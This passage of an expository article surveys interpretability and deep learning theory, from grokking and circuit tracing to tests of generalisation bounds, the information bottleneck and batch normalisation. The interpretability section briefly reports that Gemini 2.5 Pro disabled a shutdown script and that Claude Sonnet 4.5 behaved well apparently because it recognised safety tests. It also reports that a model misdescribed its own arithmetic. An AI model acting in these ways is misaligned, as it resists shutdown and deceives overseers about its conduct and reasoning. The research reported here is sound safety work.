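Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.73, so the network did worse than chance without the ten directions. Removing nearly everything else lowered the loss. These improvements have little practical value because the loss was already close to zero, but they are evidence against the network having relied on another method that the analysis missed.

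The paper's claim to have fully reverse-engineered the algorithm is slightly too strong. The other 79 hidden units fit the formulas less well, and the sum of five cosines leaves 5% of the variation in the scores unexplained. Even so, a network with more than 200,000 weights has a description that fits on a few lines.

The same knowledge helped explain grokking, the delayed jump in performance on new data. Nanda and colleagues tested saved versions of the network with only the five key frequencies, and then without them. For about 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised examples and did not use these frequencies. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it gradually developed the wave method, although its performance on new data hardly changed. The jump came after that, as the memorised solution faded away.

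A standard penalty on large weights seems to drive the switch from memorising to the wave method, because the wave method needs smaller weights. Networks trained without this penalty or a similar one did not grok. But Nanda and colleagues learned the frequencies from the finished network, and they could not predict when a jump would occur.

### What followed the 2023 result

Other researchers soon studied the same small problem. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to other operations from group theory, to find out whether different networks learn the same solutions. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* reports that networks trained on modular addition do not always use the method found in 2023. The result therefore applies to the networks the team examined, not to every network that can add.

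*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) is about a network that multiplies modulo 113. Earlier studies that looked for waves in such networks had found a mixture of all the frequencies, which seemed to show that the networks work in a less interpretable way. But multiplication becomes addition if we write each number as a power of the same base and work with the exponents. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 is the second power and 6 is the third. To multiply 2 by 6, we add the exponents to get 5 and look up the fifth power, which is 5. This is correct, because 12 is 5 modulo 7. When the researchers analysed the network in terms of exponents, a few waves again described it well.

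### Why a claim about one network is easier to test

Fourier analysis, the mathematics of waves, is as much an interpretive framework as sparse coding or statistical physics. But researchers in mechanistic interpretability think their results escape the Rorschach critique because they use the framework to make a claim about one network with fixed weights. Nanda and colleagues, for example, named five frequencies in a particular network, and anyone with its weights can check whether they are there. Charles's derivation for sparse coding, by contrast, left open whether any trained network met its conditions.

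Interventions make the check stricter. If the network had worked some unrelated way, removing ten of the hundreds of directions in its hidden layer would probably not have ruined it, and removing all the others would probably have damaged it. An intervention can still give the expected result when the explanation is wrong, so passing such a test is strong evidence but not proof.

The work on multiplication shows that the wave analysis does not produce a simple picture of every network, which makes its simple picture of the addition network more credible. It also shows that a network may look unreadable only because nobody has tried the right mathematics, which is a weakness of the approach.

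A claim about one network is also less useful to someone who wants general principles. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" of what networks now do, and that researchers need to study the forest as well as the trees. To answer his objection, researchers had to show that the method works on language models.

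### What researchers have found in language models

The most detailed attempt so far is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model the company had released in October 2024. They trained a more readable substitute for part of the model, with 30 million features in place of its hidden units. For a given prompt, they drew a graph showing which features contributed to the output and how they affected one another. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains the technique.

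A graph of the substitute is only a hypothesis about the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on the original. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the results, which kept them from adjusting the labels to fit.

In one case, the model correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have represented Texas as an intermediate step. The graph contained features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both the two-step route and a shortcut.

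Lindsey and colleagues also found evidence that a language model can choose a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it, even though it produces one word at a time. In a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a chosen end word, either "rabbit" or "green", into a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for upcoming rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always choose its rhymes in advance, or the substitute may have missed the relevant features.

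The model's arithmetic is the most exact test. To add 36 and 59, it used one path that estimated the size of the answer and another that found the last digit. The second path depended on a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and together the two paths gave 95. Other researchers reported a different method, based on rotation, in language models the same year. When someone asked the model how it had got the answer, its output described the method children learn at school, with a carried 1, which was not the mechanism it had used.

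The same feature was active in texts that contain no sums. One was a list of scientific references, where the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Nine and nine make 18, so the new last digit could be predicted from the explanation, but not from a vague statement that the model "does arithmetic".

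They also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they identified as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. However, they had to set the synonym features to about six times their normal strength, which put the model into a state it would not reach by itself.

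### How much of a model these accounts cover

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from these successes, and they say that even these cases capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The success rate on prompts doesn't measure how much of the model as a whole they can explain, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

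Some of the gaps come from the method. The graphs take as given the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words affect the next one. In the experiment with opposites, an important step seemed to work by changing the attention, so the graph could not show it. The substitute also reproduces the original imperfectly, and the researchers fill the difference with error terms they cannot interpret. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that substitutes of this type can match a network's behaviour while misdescribing its steps.

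Other gaps seem to come from the model. Lindsey and colleagues found most consistently that the mechanisms were complicated even for simple prompts, and they suspect that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe them faithfully. This is close to what Lillicrap and Kording predicted for networks that deal with the everyday world. The complexity also limits the method's use for safety. If researchers looked for signs of deception and found none, Lindsey and colleagues would count this as only weak evidence that the model was safe, because the method had a good chance of missing them.

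The features themselves may be the wrong parts to look for. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by Goodfire, a company with a commercial interest in the subject, argues that networks often represent a quantity as a position along a curve, whereas the usual methods look for straight directions. Goodfire's researchers trained a small model to predict the next picture of a car driving in a valley. The model represented the car's position internally along a curve. Moving the representation along that curve moved the car smoothly over the hill in the predicted picture, but moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve garbled the picture or made the car jump to another place.

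Goodfire found a curve in a language model along which words were ordered by how well they rhyme with "door". A sparse autoencoder had split the curve across 23 features, with labels such as words beginning with "Hor" and the names of parties in legal opinions. Each label was accurate for its piece of the curve, but someone reading the list would be unlikely to guess that the features had to do with rhyme.

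### Full explanations or useful interventions

By the end of 2025, leading researchers openly disagreed about whether to keep aiming for complete explanations. Nanda, who had led the work on modular addition, told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead. His team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It would instead work on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and judge its methods by whether they helped solve those problems.

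The team's main example is a test of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misconduct in Anthropic's existing safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate of misconduct rose to about 8%. They did this knowing very little about how the model worked, and more elaborate methods based on sparse autoencoders did no better. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that it is hard to be sure the new behaviour in such experiments isn't a side effect of the intervention.

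Their own disappointing results also influenced the team. They had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, mostly by reducing the difference between the original activations and the rewritten ones, but then found they could not tell how much a smaller difference mattered. They had expected classifiers built on readable features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders did help them discover things they had not thought to look for, such as features that mark whether a model has facts about a person.

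The team gives several reasons why complete reverse engineering still seems far away. Features overlap across layers as well as within them. Current models also write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so the algorithm that matters may extend over thousands of steps. Networks also show self-repair. When researchers disable one part, others can take over its function, so an ablation may make an important part look unimportant.

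Sometimes the team could explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an experiment in which Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused by conflicting instructions. They added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied. This is a good causal test of why the model disabled the script, but it does not identify an algorithm in the weights.

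Leo Gao of OpenAI argued the opposite in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which gives his personal opinion. He compares pragmatic methods to fixing broken software by changing settings until it works again. The fix may last, but someone who doesn't know why it worked can't tell when it will stop working. Future AI systems will probably differ from current ones, so he prefers knowledge that is likely to carry over. He also thinks understanding matters most for questions that can't be answered by observing behaviour alone, such as whether a model is behaving well only to deceive its users.

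Gao disputes that the ambitious programme lacks ways to measure progress. Researchers can disable everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. In a well-known 2022 study of a small language model, explaining how the model chose the right name to complete a sentence took more than two dozen attention heads, with 64 channels each. Gao says that his team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and units, and that these circuits pass a slightly stricter test. But the team found them in models it had trained to be easy to read. He guesses that the technique could be extended to existing models, but admits that every current explanation scores zero on the strictest tests proposed.

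Critics of the pragmatic approach add that useful results are a poor guide to understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post from 2026, argues that if researchers must always compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, only work that outperforms those methods will survive, whether or not it explains anything. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should continue with open-ended work, and claims only that one more researcher would usually do more good on a practical problem.

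A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* questioned whether the ambitious goal can be stated in a form that people could reach. Nobody could hold all the details of a large model in mind. Given enough time, a person might be able to answer any single question about it. But to be certain of the answer, they would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that overturns it, which again requires knowing the whole network. They could settle for answers that are very likely to be right, but the commenter thought that self-repair makes even this difficult in practice. The commenter also saw little reason to call this goal ambitious, since pragmatic researchers want much the same thing.

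## Whether well-known theories held up when tested on real networks

Interpretability researchers test a claim about one network by changing the network and watching its output. Others have tested whole theories of deep learning in a similar way, by changing the training data, the activation function or the size of the network and checking whether the theory's predictions still hold. Researchers had relied on some of these theories for years before anyone ran such a test.

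### Networks that fit random labels

In statistical learning theory, researchers try to guarantee that a model with few errors on its training data will also make few errors on new data. The difference between the two error rates is the generalisation gap. The classical guarantees depend on capacity, which measures how flexibly a class of models can fit arbitrary labels. One measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in the plane it is 3, because a line can separate the corners of a triangle however we label them, but no set of four points allows this. For example, no line can separate one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other pair, which is the exclusive-or labelling.

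Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set out the main theorem. A class of models has a guarantee that holds for every possible source of data exactly when its capacity, measured by VC dimension, is finite, and the guarantee gets stronger as the capacity falls. In neural networks, capacity grows with the number of weights, although a model class can have high capacity with few parameters. The curves sin(αx), for example, have one parameter and an infinite VC dimension. Large networks have far more weights than training examples, so the theorem gives them no useful guarantee. It might still give one if training only ever reaches a small part of what the architecture can represent, and that part has a low capacity.

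Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested that hope. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one, then trained standard networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three of these networks, trained without weight decay or data augmentation.

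| Network | Random labels: training | Random labels: test | True labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception network | 100 | 9.78 | 85.75 |
| AlexNet | 99.82 | 9.86 | 76.07 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 100 | 10.48 | 52.39 |

The networks fitted the random training labels almost perfectly but did no better on the test than guessing, which gives 10%, so they had learned nothing that carried over to new images. Training took longer than with true labels, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network reached 95.2% training accuracy on a million images with random labels from 1,000 categories. Networks also fitted images made of pure noise.

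Because only the labels had changed, any explanation based solely on the architecture and the training algorithm would imply the same gap in both cases. But the Inception network's gap was about 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. This rules out capacity as an explanation, including the capacity of the smaller set of functions that training can reach. It also rules out uniform stability, a measure of how much a learning algorithm's result depends on any single example, because its definition ignores the labels.

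Another classical explanation is regularisation, the use of techniques that discourage complicated solutions. Zhang and colleagues found that the Inception network reached 85.75% test accuracy without weight decay or data augmentation, and 89.05% with both. These techniques helped, but most of the network's success did not depend on them.

The experiment does not refute the theorem. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that low capacity is necessary for a guarantee over all possible data, but a model without such a guarantee can still do well on the data it is given. They also give a reason why this kind of guarantee cannot explain networks that fit noisy data perfectly. Suppose chance makes 10% of labels unpredictable. Every model then has a true error of at least 10%. If a network has no training errors, the gap between its training error and its true error is at least 10 points, however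 much data it is trained on, so no valid bound on the gap can shrink below that.

### Bounds that grow while the error falls

Theorists responded by replacing the number of weights in their bounds with quantities they could measure in the trained network, such as the size of the weights or their distance from their starting values. They hoped gradient descent would keep these quantities small when the labels were real.

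Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how such bounds change with the amount of data. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units to read handwritten digits, updating the weights after every example. As the number of training examples, m, grew, the test error fell roughly in proportion to m^(−0.43). But the weights also ended up farther from their starting values, and the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore cut the error to about 37% of its former value and made the bounds at least 4.8 times as large.

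In this experiment the bounds were loose and also got the trend wrong, so the common defence that their constants are crude but the trend is right does not apply. The bounds did better with larger batches, so the failure depends partly on the training settings.

Nagarajan and Kolter then looked for the cause in the method of proof. Uniform convergence, the method behind nearly all these bounds, requires training error and true error to be close for every candidate model at once. They constructed cases in which this provably fails, even when the candidates are limited to models that gradient descent finds, all with true error below some small ε. In these cases, the best bound the method can give is at least 1 − ε, so it guarantees almost nothing about the models' accuracy.

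A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier adds a contribution from an example's signal to one from its noise, and is right when the total is positive. The signal contributes 1. The classifier has also learned a trace of each training example's noise, which adds 3 for that example and about 0 for a new one. Training examples then score 4 and new ones about 1, so the classifier gets both right. If noise is equally likely to point either way, a dataset with the noise in every training example reversed was just as likely to turn up. The same classifier would score those examples 1 − 3 = −2 and get them all wrong. Every training set has such a counterpart, so for any training set there is a good classifier that fails on it, and a bound that covers every good classifier has to allow for that failure.

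The proof covers particular linear classifiers and wide networks and leaves open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

### Comparing the measures on thousands of networks

Most proposals of this kind were originally tested on only a few networks. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 trained networks. For the main analysis, they varied seven settings, including depth, width and learning rate, with three values each, and trained the resulting 3^7 = 2,187 networks to nearly the same loss on CIFAR-10.

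They scored each measure by checking, for every pair of networks, whether the one with the higher value also had the larger generalisation gap. The score is 1 if the ranking is always right, 0 if it is no better than chance and −1 if it is always wrong.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Bound based on the product of the layers' spectral norms | −0.537 |
| VC dimension | −0.251 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 |
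| A standard PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 |
| Path norm | 0.373 |
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of each weight | 0.484 |
| The true gap with a little random noise added | 0.714 |

The spectral norm of a layer is the most its weights can stretch an input. Theorists had proved that a small product of these norms limits the generalization gap, but in practice networks with smaller products tended to have larger gaps. This didn't contradict the theorem, because the bound was far above the actual gaps. The sharpness measure, which depends on how far one can disturb the weights before the training error reaches 10%, did best of those in the table, ranking about 74% of pairs correctly.

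Even a moderately good score can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues calculated that ranking networks by depth alone, with ties broken at random, would score 0.362, almost as much as the path norm. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results across the seven settings. In this comparison, the depth measure's score fell to 0.11, while the sharpness measure scored 0.516.

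Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to judging measures by their average performance, because an average can hide a theory's complete failure on one kind of change. They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments and looked at each measure's worst case. For every measure, there was some change of settings where it was wrong every time about whether generalization would improve or worsen. Most measures handled changes in the amount of data well, but all of them had difficulty with changes in depth and width.

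This standard is severe, since a theory can be useful even if it holds only within limits. Dziugaite and colleagues accept this, and use a linear classifier to show why a measure may work in one setting and not in another. One can prove an upper bound on such a classifier's error that is small when its weights are small. But doubling all the weights doubles the bound and leaves every classification unchanged. Small weights were a sign that the data were easy to separate, not the cause of the classifier's accuracy.

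### Bounds for models that compress

A different family of bounds did better. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, starts from a bound that applies to any list of possible models. Before seeing the data, give each model h a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1. With n independent training examples, the following holds for all the models with probability at least 1 − δ:

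error on new data ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

If a code fixed in advance can describe a model in C bits, the model can be given a weight close to 2^(−C). The bound is then good for models with a short description, no matter how many other models the architecture could represent.

The small Inception network has 1,649,402 parameters, which take about 53 million bits to store at the usual 32 bits each. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the square root in the bound is about 19, so the bound limits the error to 1,900%. Researchers call a bound vacuous when it guarantees nothing better than guessing. To keep the gap between training and test error below 50 percentage points with 95% confidence, the network's description would have to fit into about 4,500 bytes. To keep it below 10 points, the description would have to fit into fewer than 180 bytes.

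A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes cannot be compressed below about 166,000 bits, because the labels can be recovered from it and storing them takes that many bits. The square root in the bound is then about 1.07, so the bound guarantees nothing, which is correct for random labels. A network trained on real labels may compress far more, so the bound can distinguish the two cases in the random-label experiment, which capacity could not.

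PAC-Bayes bounds improve on this by describing a whole region of networks that work about equally well, which takes fewer bits than describing a single network exactly. Wilson reports that a bound from 2022 guaranteed an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with 95% probability, for a network with millions of parameters.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) addressed three further problems that language models raise. The words in a text depend on one another, so they counted each document as one example. The usual loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct word a probability close to zero, so they mixed the model's predictions with a small share of random guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a share of 10%, for instance, no word's probability falls below two in a million and no loss exceeds 19 bits. Finally,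 they restricted training to weight changes that a short list of numbers can describe.

Lotfi and colleagues produced the first non-vacuous generalization bounds for language models, including one with more than 800 million parameters. A bound counts as non-vacuous here if it guarantees better performance than choosing words at random. Larger models had better bounds. Lotfi and colleagues take the results as proof that language models do more than repeat their training text. But the bounds apply to specially compressed models with altered predictions, and they cover new documents from the same source as the training text, not unfamiliar tasks.

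*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) builds on this method by counting tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, instead of documents. This could help because it increases n in the formula. If each document has 1,000 tokens, n becomes 1,000 times larger, so a description 1,000 times longer gives the same gap. The proof has to be different, however, because tokens depend on one another.

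### Whether the older theory was enough

Wilson concludes that generalisation never needed rethinking. PAC-Bayes bounds are decades old, and much simpler models show the same supposedly mysterious behaviour. His main example is a polynomial of very high order with a penalty that rises steeply for the higher powers. Take the penalty 10^j × w_j² for the coefficient of x^j, and ask for the cheapest polynomial that passes exactly through (0, 0) and (1, 1). When the order is high, the answer is very nearly

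0.9x + 0.09x² + 0.009x³ + …

This is close to a straight line and gives about 0.47 at x = 0.5. The same polynomial could pass through dozens of random points if it were fitted to them. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning that the model can represent almost anything but is biased toward simple solutions when they fit the data. He also reports that a Gaussian process reproduces the results with partly random labels on CIFAR-10.

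Neural networks' preference for solutions that generalise need not come from gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues had suggested that it might, because in linear models gradient descent picks the solution with the smallest weights. Wilson cites later experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a network with low training loss. These networks generalised about as well as trained ones. Nobody could produce a large network this way, but the experiments suggest that most networks that fit the training data also generalise well.

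Sterkenburg and colleagues are less satisfied with appeals to simplicity. The classical theory connects generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models, but they know of no theorem that connects it to the simplicity of an individual model. Which models count as simple depends on the language used to describe them. They think appeals to simplicity now rest on a hidden assumption that the older theory did not need.

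Wilson's bound gives a stronger guarantee to individual models with shorter descriptions, but it doesn't explain why training finds networks that fit real photographs and are also short in the codes people use. The bound works for any code fixed in advance, including one that gives the shortest descriptions to bizarre functions. Such a function would get the same guarantee if it happened to fit the data. The gap is limited because few models can have short descriptions in any one code. Wilson's partial answer is that both networks and natural data tend towards compressible patterns. He calls it an open question why this tendency is stronger in larger networks.

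By 2026, theorists could prove that some trained networks generalise by checking that those networks can be compressed. They were less able to explain why the networks can be compressed. Wilson does not claim that deep learning is fully understood, and lists how networks learn their own features among its distinctive traits.

### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck theory concerns a different kind of compression, in which hidden layers discard information about the input. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked how much information each layer of a small network carried about the input and about the correct label. They reported two phases of training, in which the layers first gained information about the label and then, over a much longer period, lost information about the input. They attributed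 this loss to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent and argued that losing this information is why deep networks generalise.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network used tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. A tanh unit with a non-zero weight gives a different output for each input, so in exact arithmetic it loses no information about an input that is a single number. To get a useful measurement, they divided the range of outputs into 30 equal bins and treated outputs in the same bin as identical.

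For example, a single unit might receive one of eight equally likely inputs (±0.5, ±1, ±1.5 and ±2) and have its output sorted into bins of width 0.4. The table shows how the measured information changes as the unit's weight grows.

| Weight | tanh unit | ReLU unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 2 bits | 1.3 bits |
| 5 | 1 bit | 2 bits |

With a small weight, all the outputs fall into one bin. With a moderate weight they spread out, and with a large weight most tanh outputs fall into the two end bins, near −1 and 1. The measured information for the tanh unit therefore rises and then falls, although the exact value is 3 bits throughout. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so they keep spreading out as the weight grows, and the measured information does not go through the second phase, in which it would fall.

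In 2018, *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, by a team led by Andrew Saxe, tested the theory's main claims from 2017: that compression is general, that randomness in training causes it, and that generalisation requires it. Each claim failed a separate test. The team reproduced the compression phase with tanh units, but it generally disappeared with ReLU units. Tanh networks still compressed when trained on the full dataset at every step, which removes the randomness. Networks without compression could still generalise well.

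Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that the ReLU result came from poor estimates of information. Their reply has some support. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) adjusted the bins used to estimate information to each layer's range of outputs, and found compression in some networks without tanh units. But the compression varied greatly with the starting weights, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation.

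Goldfeld and colleagues explained much of the disagreement in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They argued that in a network without added noise, the binned figure measures clustering, or how closely a layer groups inputs of the same class. Clustering does happen during training, so the 2017 experiments had detected a real effect. But they also found evidence that clustering need not cause generalisation.

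The theory still has defenders. In *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) proved a bound on the generalisation gap that gets tighter when a layer keeps less irrelevant information about the input. This supports the claim that compression may help a network generalise, which is more modest than the 2017 claim that compression is a distinct phase of training and is required for generalisation.

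### Batch normalisation and internal covariate shift

Batch normalisation gives the values inside a network a fixed mean and spread over each batch of examples. Its inventors said it worked because it reduced internal covariate shift. Lipton and Steinhardt criticised this explanation because it gave no way to measure the shift. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues found a test that largely avoids this problem.

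Researchers trained an image classifier with batch normalisation and added random noise straight after each normalisation step. The noise's mean and spread changed at every training step, so the distribution of the next layer's inputs kept shifting and was less stable than in a network without normalisation. If batch normalisation helped by keeping these distributions stable, as originally proposed, training should have slowed down badly. Instead, the noisy network trained almost as fast as the one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than the one without any.

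Santurkar and colleagues also defined the shift in a way that relates more directly to training, as the change in one layer's gradient once the earlier layers have been updated. By this measure, batch normalisation often did not reduce the shift, and sometimes increased it. They proposed that batch normalisation works by making the loss smoother, so that the gradient remains reliable over longer steps.

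Awais, Bin Iqbal and Bae (2020) defended the original explanation in *Revisiting Internal Covariate Shift for Batch Normalization*. They built a normalisation method that had the properties named in rival explanations, including a smoother loss, but did not reduce the shift. It performed poorly, which they took as evidence that the shift matters. The two experiments are compatible if neither property is enough by itself, or if something else batch normalisation does is responsible.

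The edge-of-stability experiments also complicate the newer explanation. With full batches, the loss usually becomes more sharply curved during training until it reaches the limit set by the learning rate. A claim that one network has a smoother loss than another is therefore incomplete without the learning rate and the point in training. The noise experiment is strong evidence against the simple explanation that stable distributions make training fast, but it does not show what does.

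### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel has a much firmer mathematical basis. It describes networks whose weights barely change during training. Replacing such a network's output with a linear approximation around the starting weights gives training equations that can be solved exactly.

Very wide networks can meet this condition. Suppose a network multiplies the output of each of its n hidden units by a weight, adds the results, and divides the total by √n. If each unit outputs about 1, then to raise the network's output by 1, training has to raise each weight by only 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 units and shrinks as the network gets wider. If the network divides by n instead, each weight has to rise by 1, whatever the width.

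The theory makes accurate predictions where it applies. According to Simon and colleagues, it can predict a linearised network's average error on new data for any target function, and it reproduces double descent and scaling laws. It is unclear whether ordinary networks behave like linearised ones.

The two-weight network from the theory of training shows how inaccurate the kernel approximation can be. The network's output is abx, and the product ab approaches its target s at a rate of (a² + b²)(s − ab). The approximation holds a² + b² at its starting value, which is 0.002 when the weights are equal and ab starts at 0.001. It then predicts that the network will reach half its target at time 346, whether the target is 4 or 1. The real network takes 1.04 for a target of 4 and 3.45 for a target of 1, because a² + b² grows as the weights do. The approximation therefore gets the speed wrong and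 misses that the larger target is learned faster. It works much better if both weights start at 10 and we subtract the initial output. For a target of 4, the product then only has to move from 100 to 104, and a² + b² rises by just 4%.

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, measured how much accuracy a full-sized network loses when its features are fixed. They computed the exact kernel for infinitely wide convolutional networks, and the best kernel classified about 77% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly. This was a record for a method of this type, but about six percentage points below the corresponding ordinary network trained without aids such as batch normalisation. The gap to the best ordinary networks was wider, because full training recipes use these aids.

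Some of the same researchers found the kernel more competitive on small datasets. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019) reported that the kernel outperformed both ordinary networks and random forests, a standard method for tables of data, on a collection of small classification tasks. A fixed set of features can be an advantage when there is too little data to learn better ones. Simon and colleagues also cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further for a particular purpose) leaves it close to the linear regime.

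But they conclude that this limit is not the right one to study for training from scratch. It often overestimates how much data a network needs, because a network that learns features can exploit structure that a fixed kernel misses. Theorists have proved this advantage for some simplified tasks. They turned instead to the infinite-width limit behind μP, in which features change.

### Singular learning theory

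Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory deals with Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner uses the data to give every possible set of weights a probability, rather than settling on one set. Which weights dominate depends on how low their loss is and how many similar weights do nearly as well. The theory measures the second factor with the learning coefficient, λ, which describes how quickly the volume of good weights shrinks as the allowed loss decreases.

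If the loss is w² near its minimum, a 10,000 times stricter limit on the loss makes the range of acceptable weights 100 times narrower, and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range becomes only 10 times narrower, and λ is 1/4. A minimum as flat as w⁴ is called singular. The theory includes a proof that, with enough data, λ determines how strongly a learner favours a solution. Researchers have estimated λ in trained networks and found that it changes in informative ways as the networks learn.

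A forum post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning, but not the thermodynamic*, argues that such experiments do not confirm the theory. Its author accepts the theorem, praises the experiments, and co-authored one of them. The post objects that the estimated quantity corresponds to heat capacity, which has a meaning in any theory that borrows from thermodynamics. Finding that it tracks learning is therefore no evidence that singularities are the reason.

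A tiny change to the loss can also remove a singularity. Adding a small term to the example makes the loss w⁴ + 0.0001w². When the loss is well above about 10^(−8), the first term dominates and measuring λ gives roughly 1/4. Below that, the second term dominates and gives the true λ of 1/2. Since n training examples can only distinguish losses that differ by about 1/n, a learner would need about 100 million examples before the theorem's limit described it. According to the post, the number needed can grow exponentially with the number of weights in a network.

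One of the post's two counterexamples is a network that learns modular addition. Physicists had already made exact predictions about this network, and experiments confirmed them. To a first approximation, each hidden unit's weights behave like a random draw from the same distribution. Singular learning theory requires the main term in the result to be a fraction, but here that term comes from the distribution and need not be one.

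The other counterexample is the task of writing a weight matrix as the product of two smaller ones. The theory applies if some of the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its separate patterns) are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In real networks, the singular values fall off gradually, with the i-th roughly proportional to i^(−0.4). The thousandth is then about 6% of the first and hardly differs from its neighbours, so there is no gap to justify treating the later ones as zero. The author says the theory fails to predict even the general shape of the curve here.

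The post leaves out much of the mathematics behind this second claim, so it makes a weaker case than the published tests of the other theories. It also does not rule out that singularities matter in some suitably simplified description of a network, and its author hopes they do. Under the looser reading, researchers keep a useful measurement but lose the explanation that came with it.

### Where each explanation broke down

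Most of the mathematics in these five theories is correct, so checking the proofs would not have exposed the problems. These were usually in how the theories applied the mathematics to real networks.

In some cases that step was a false assumption. The capacity explanation assumed that training in effect chooses from a limited set of functions, and the experiments with random labels showed that it does not. The 2017 version of the information bottleneck theory assumed that compression was general and that it came from randomness in training. Results with a different activation function counted against the first assumption, and a run without randomness counted against the second. Such mistakes are relatively easy to find, because a single network can contradict the assumption.

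Other results are true but uninformative about the networks people use. These include an error bound of 1,900%, the kernel limit as an account of how features form, and a theorem that needs exponentially many examples. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, gives proofs that gradient descent converges as another case. Gradient descent also converges on random labels, so such a proof may reveal nothing about generalisation. Putting realistic numbers into a theorem often exposes this problem. Further work can sometimes fix it, as the compression bounds did for some networks.

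Internal covariate shift, small weight norms and compression in the hidden layers were plausible explanations that fitted many observations without being the cause. The tanh networks, for example, both compressed, by the binned measure, and generalised. More observations of the same networks would have kept supporting all three explanations. Researchers could distinguish them from the real causes only by adding the shift back, rescaling the weights or training a network that did not compress.

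## Whether a wrong explanation can look as good as a right one

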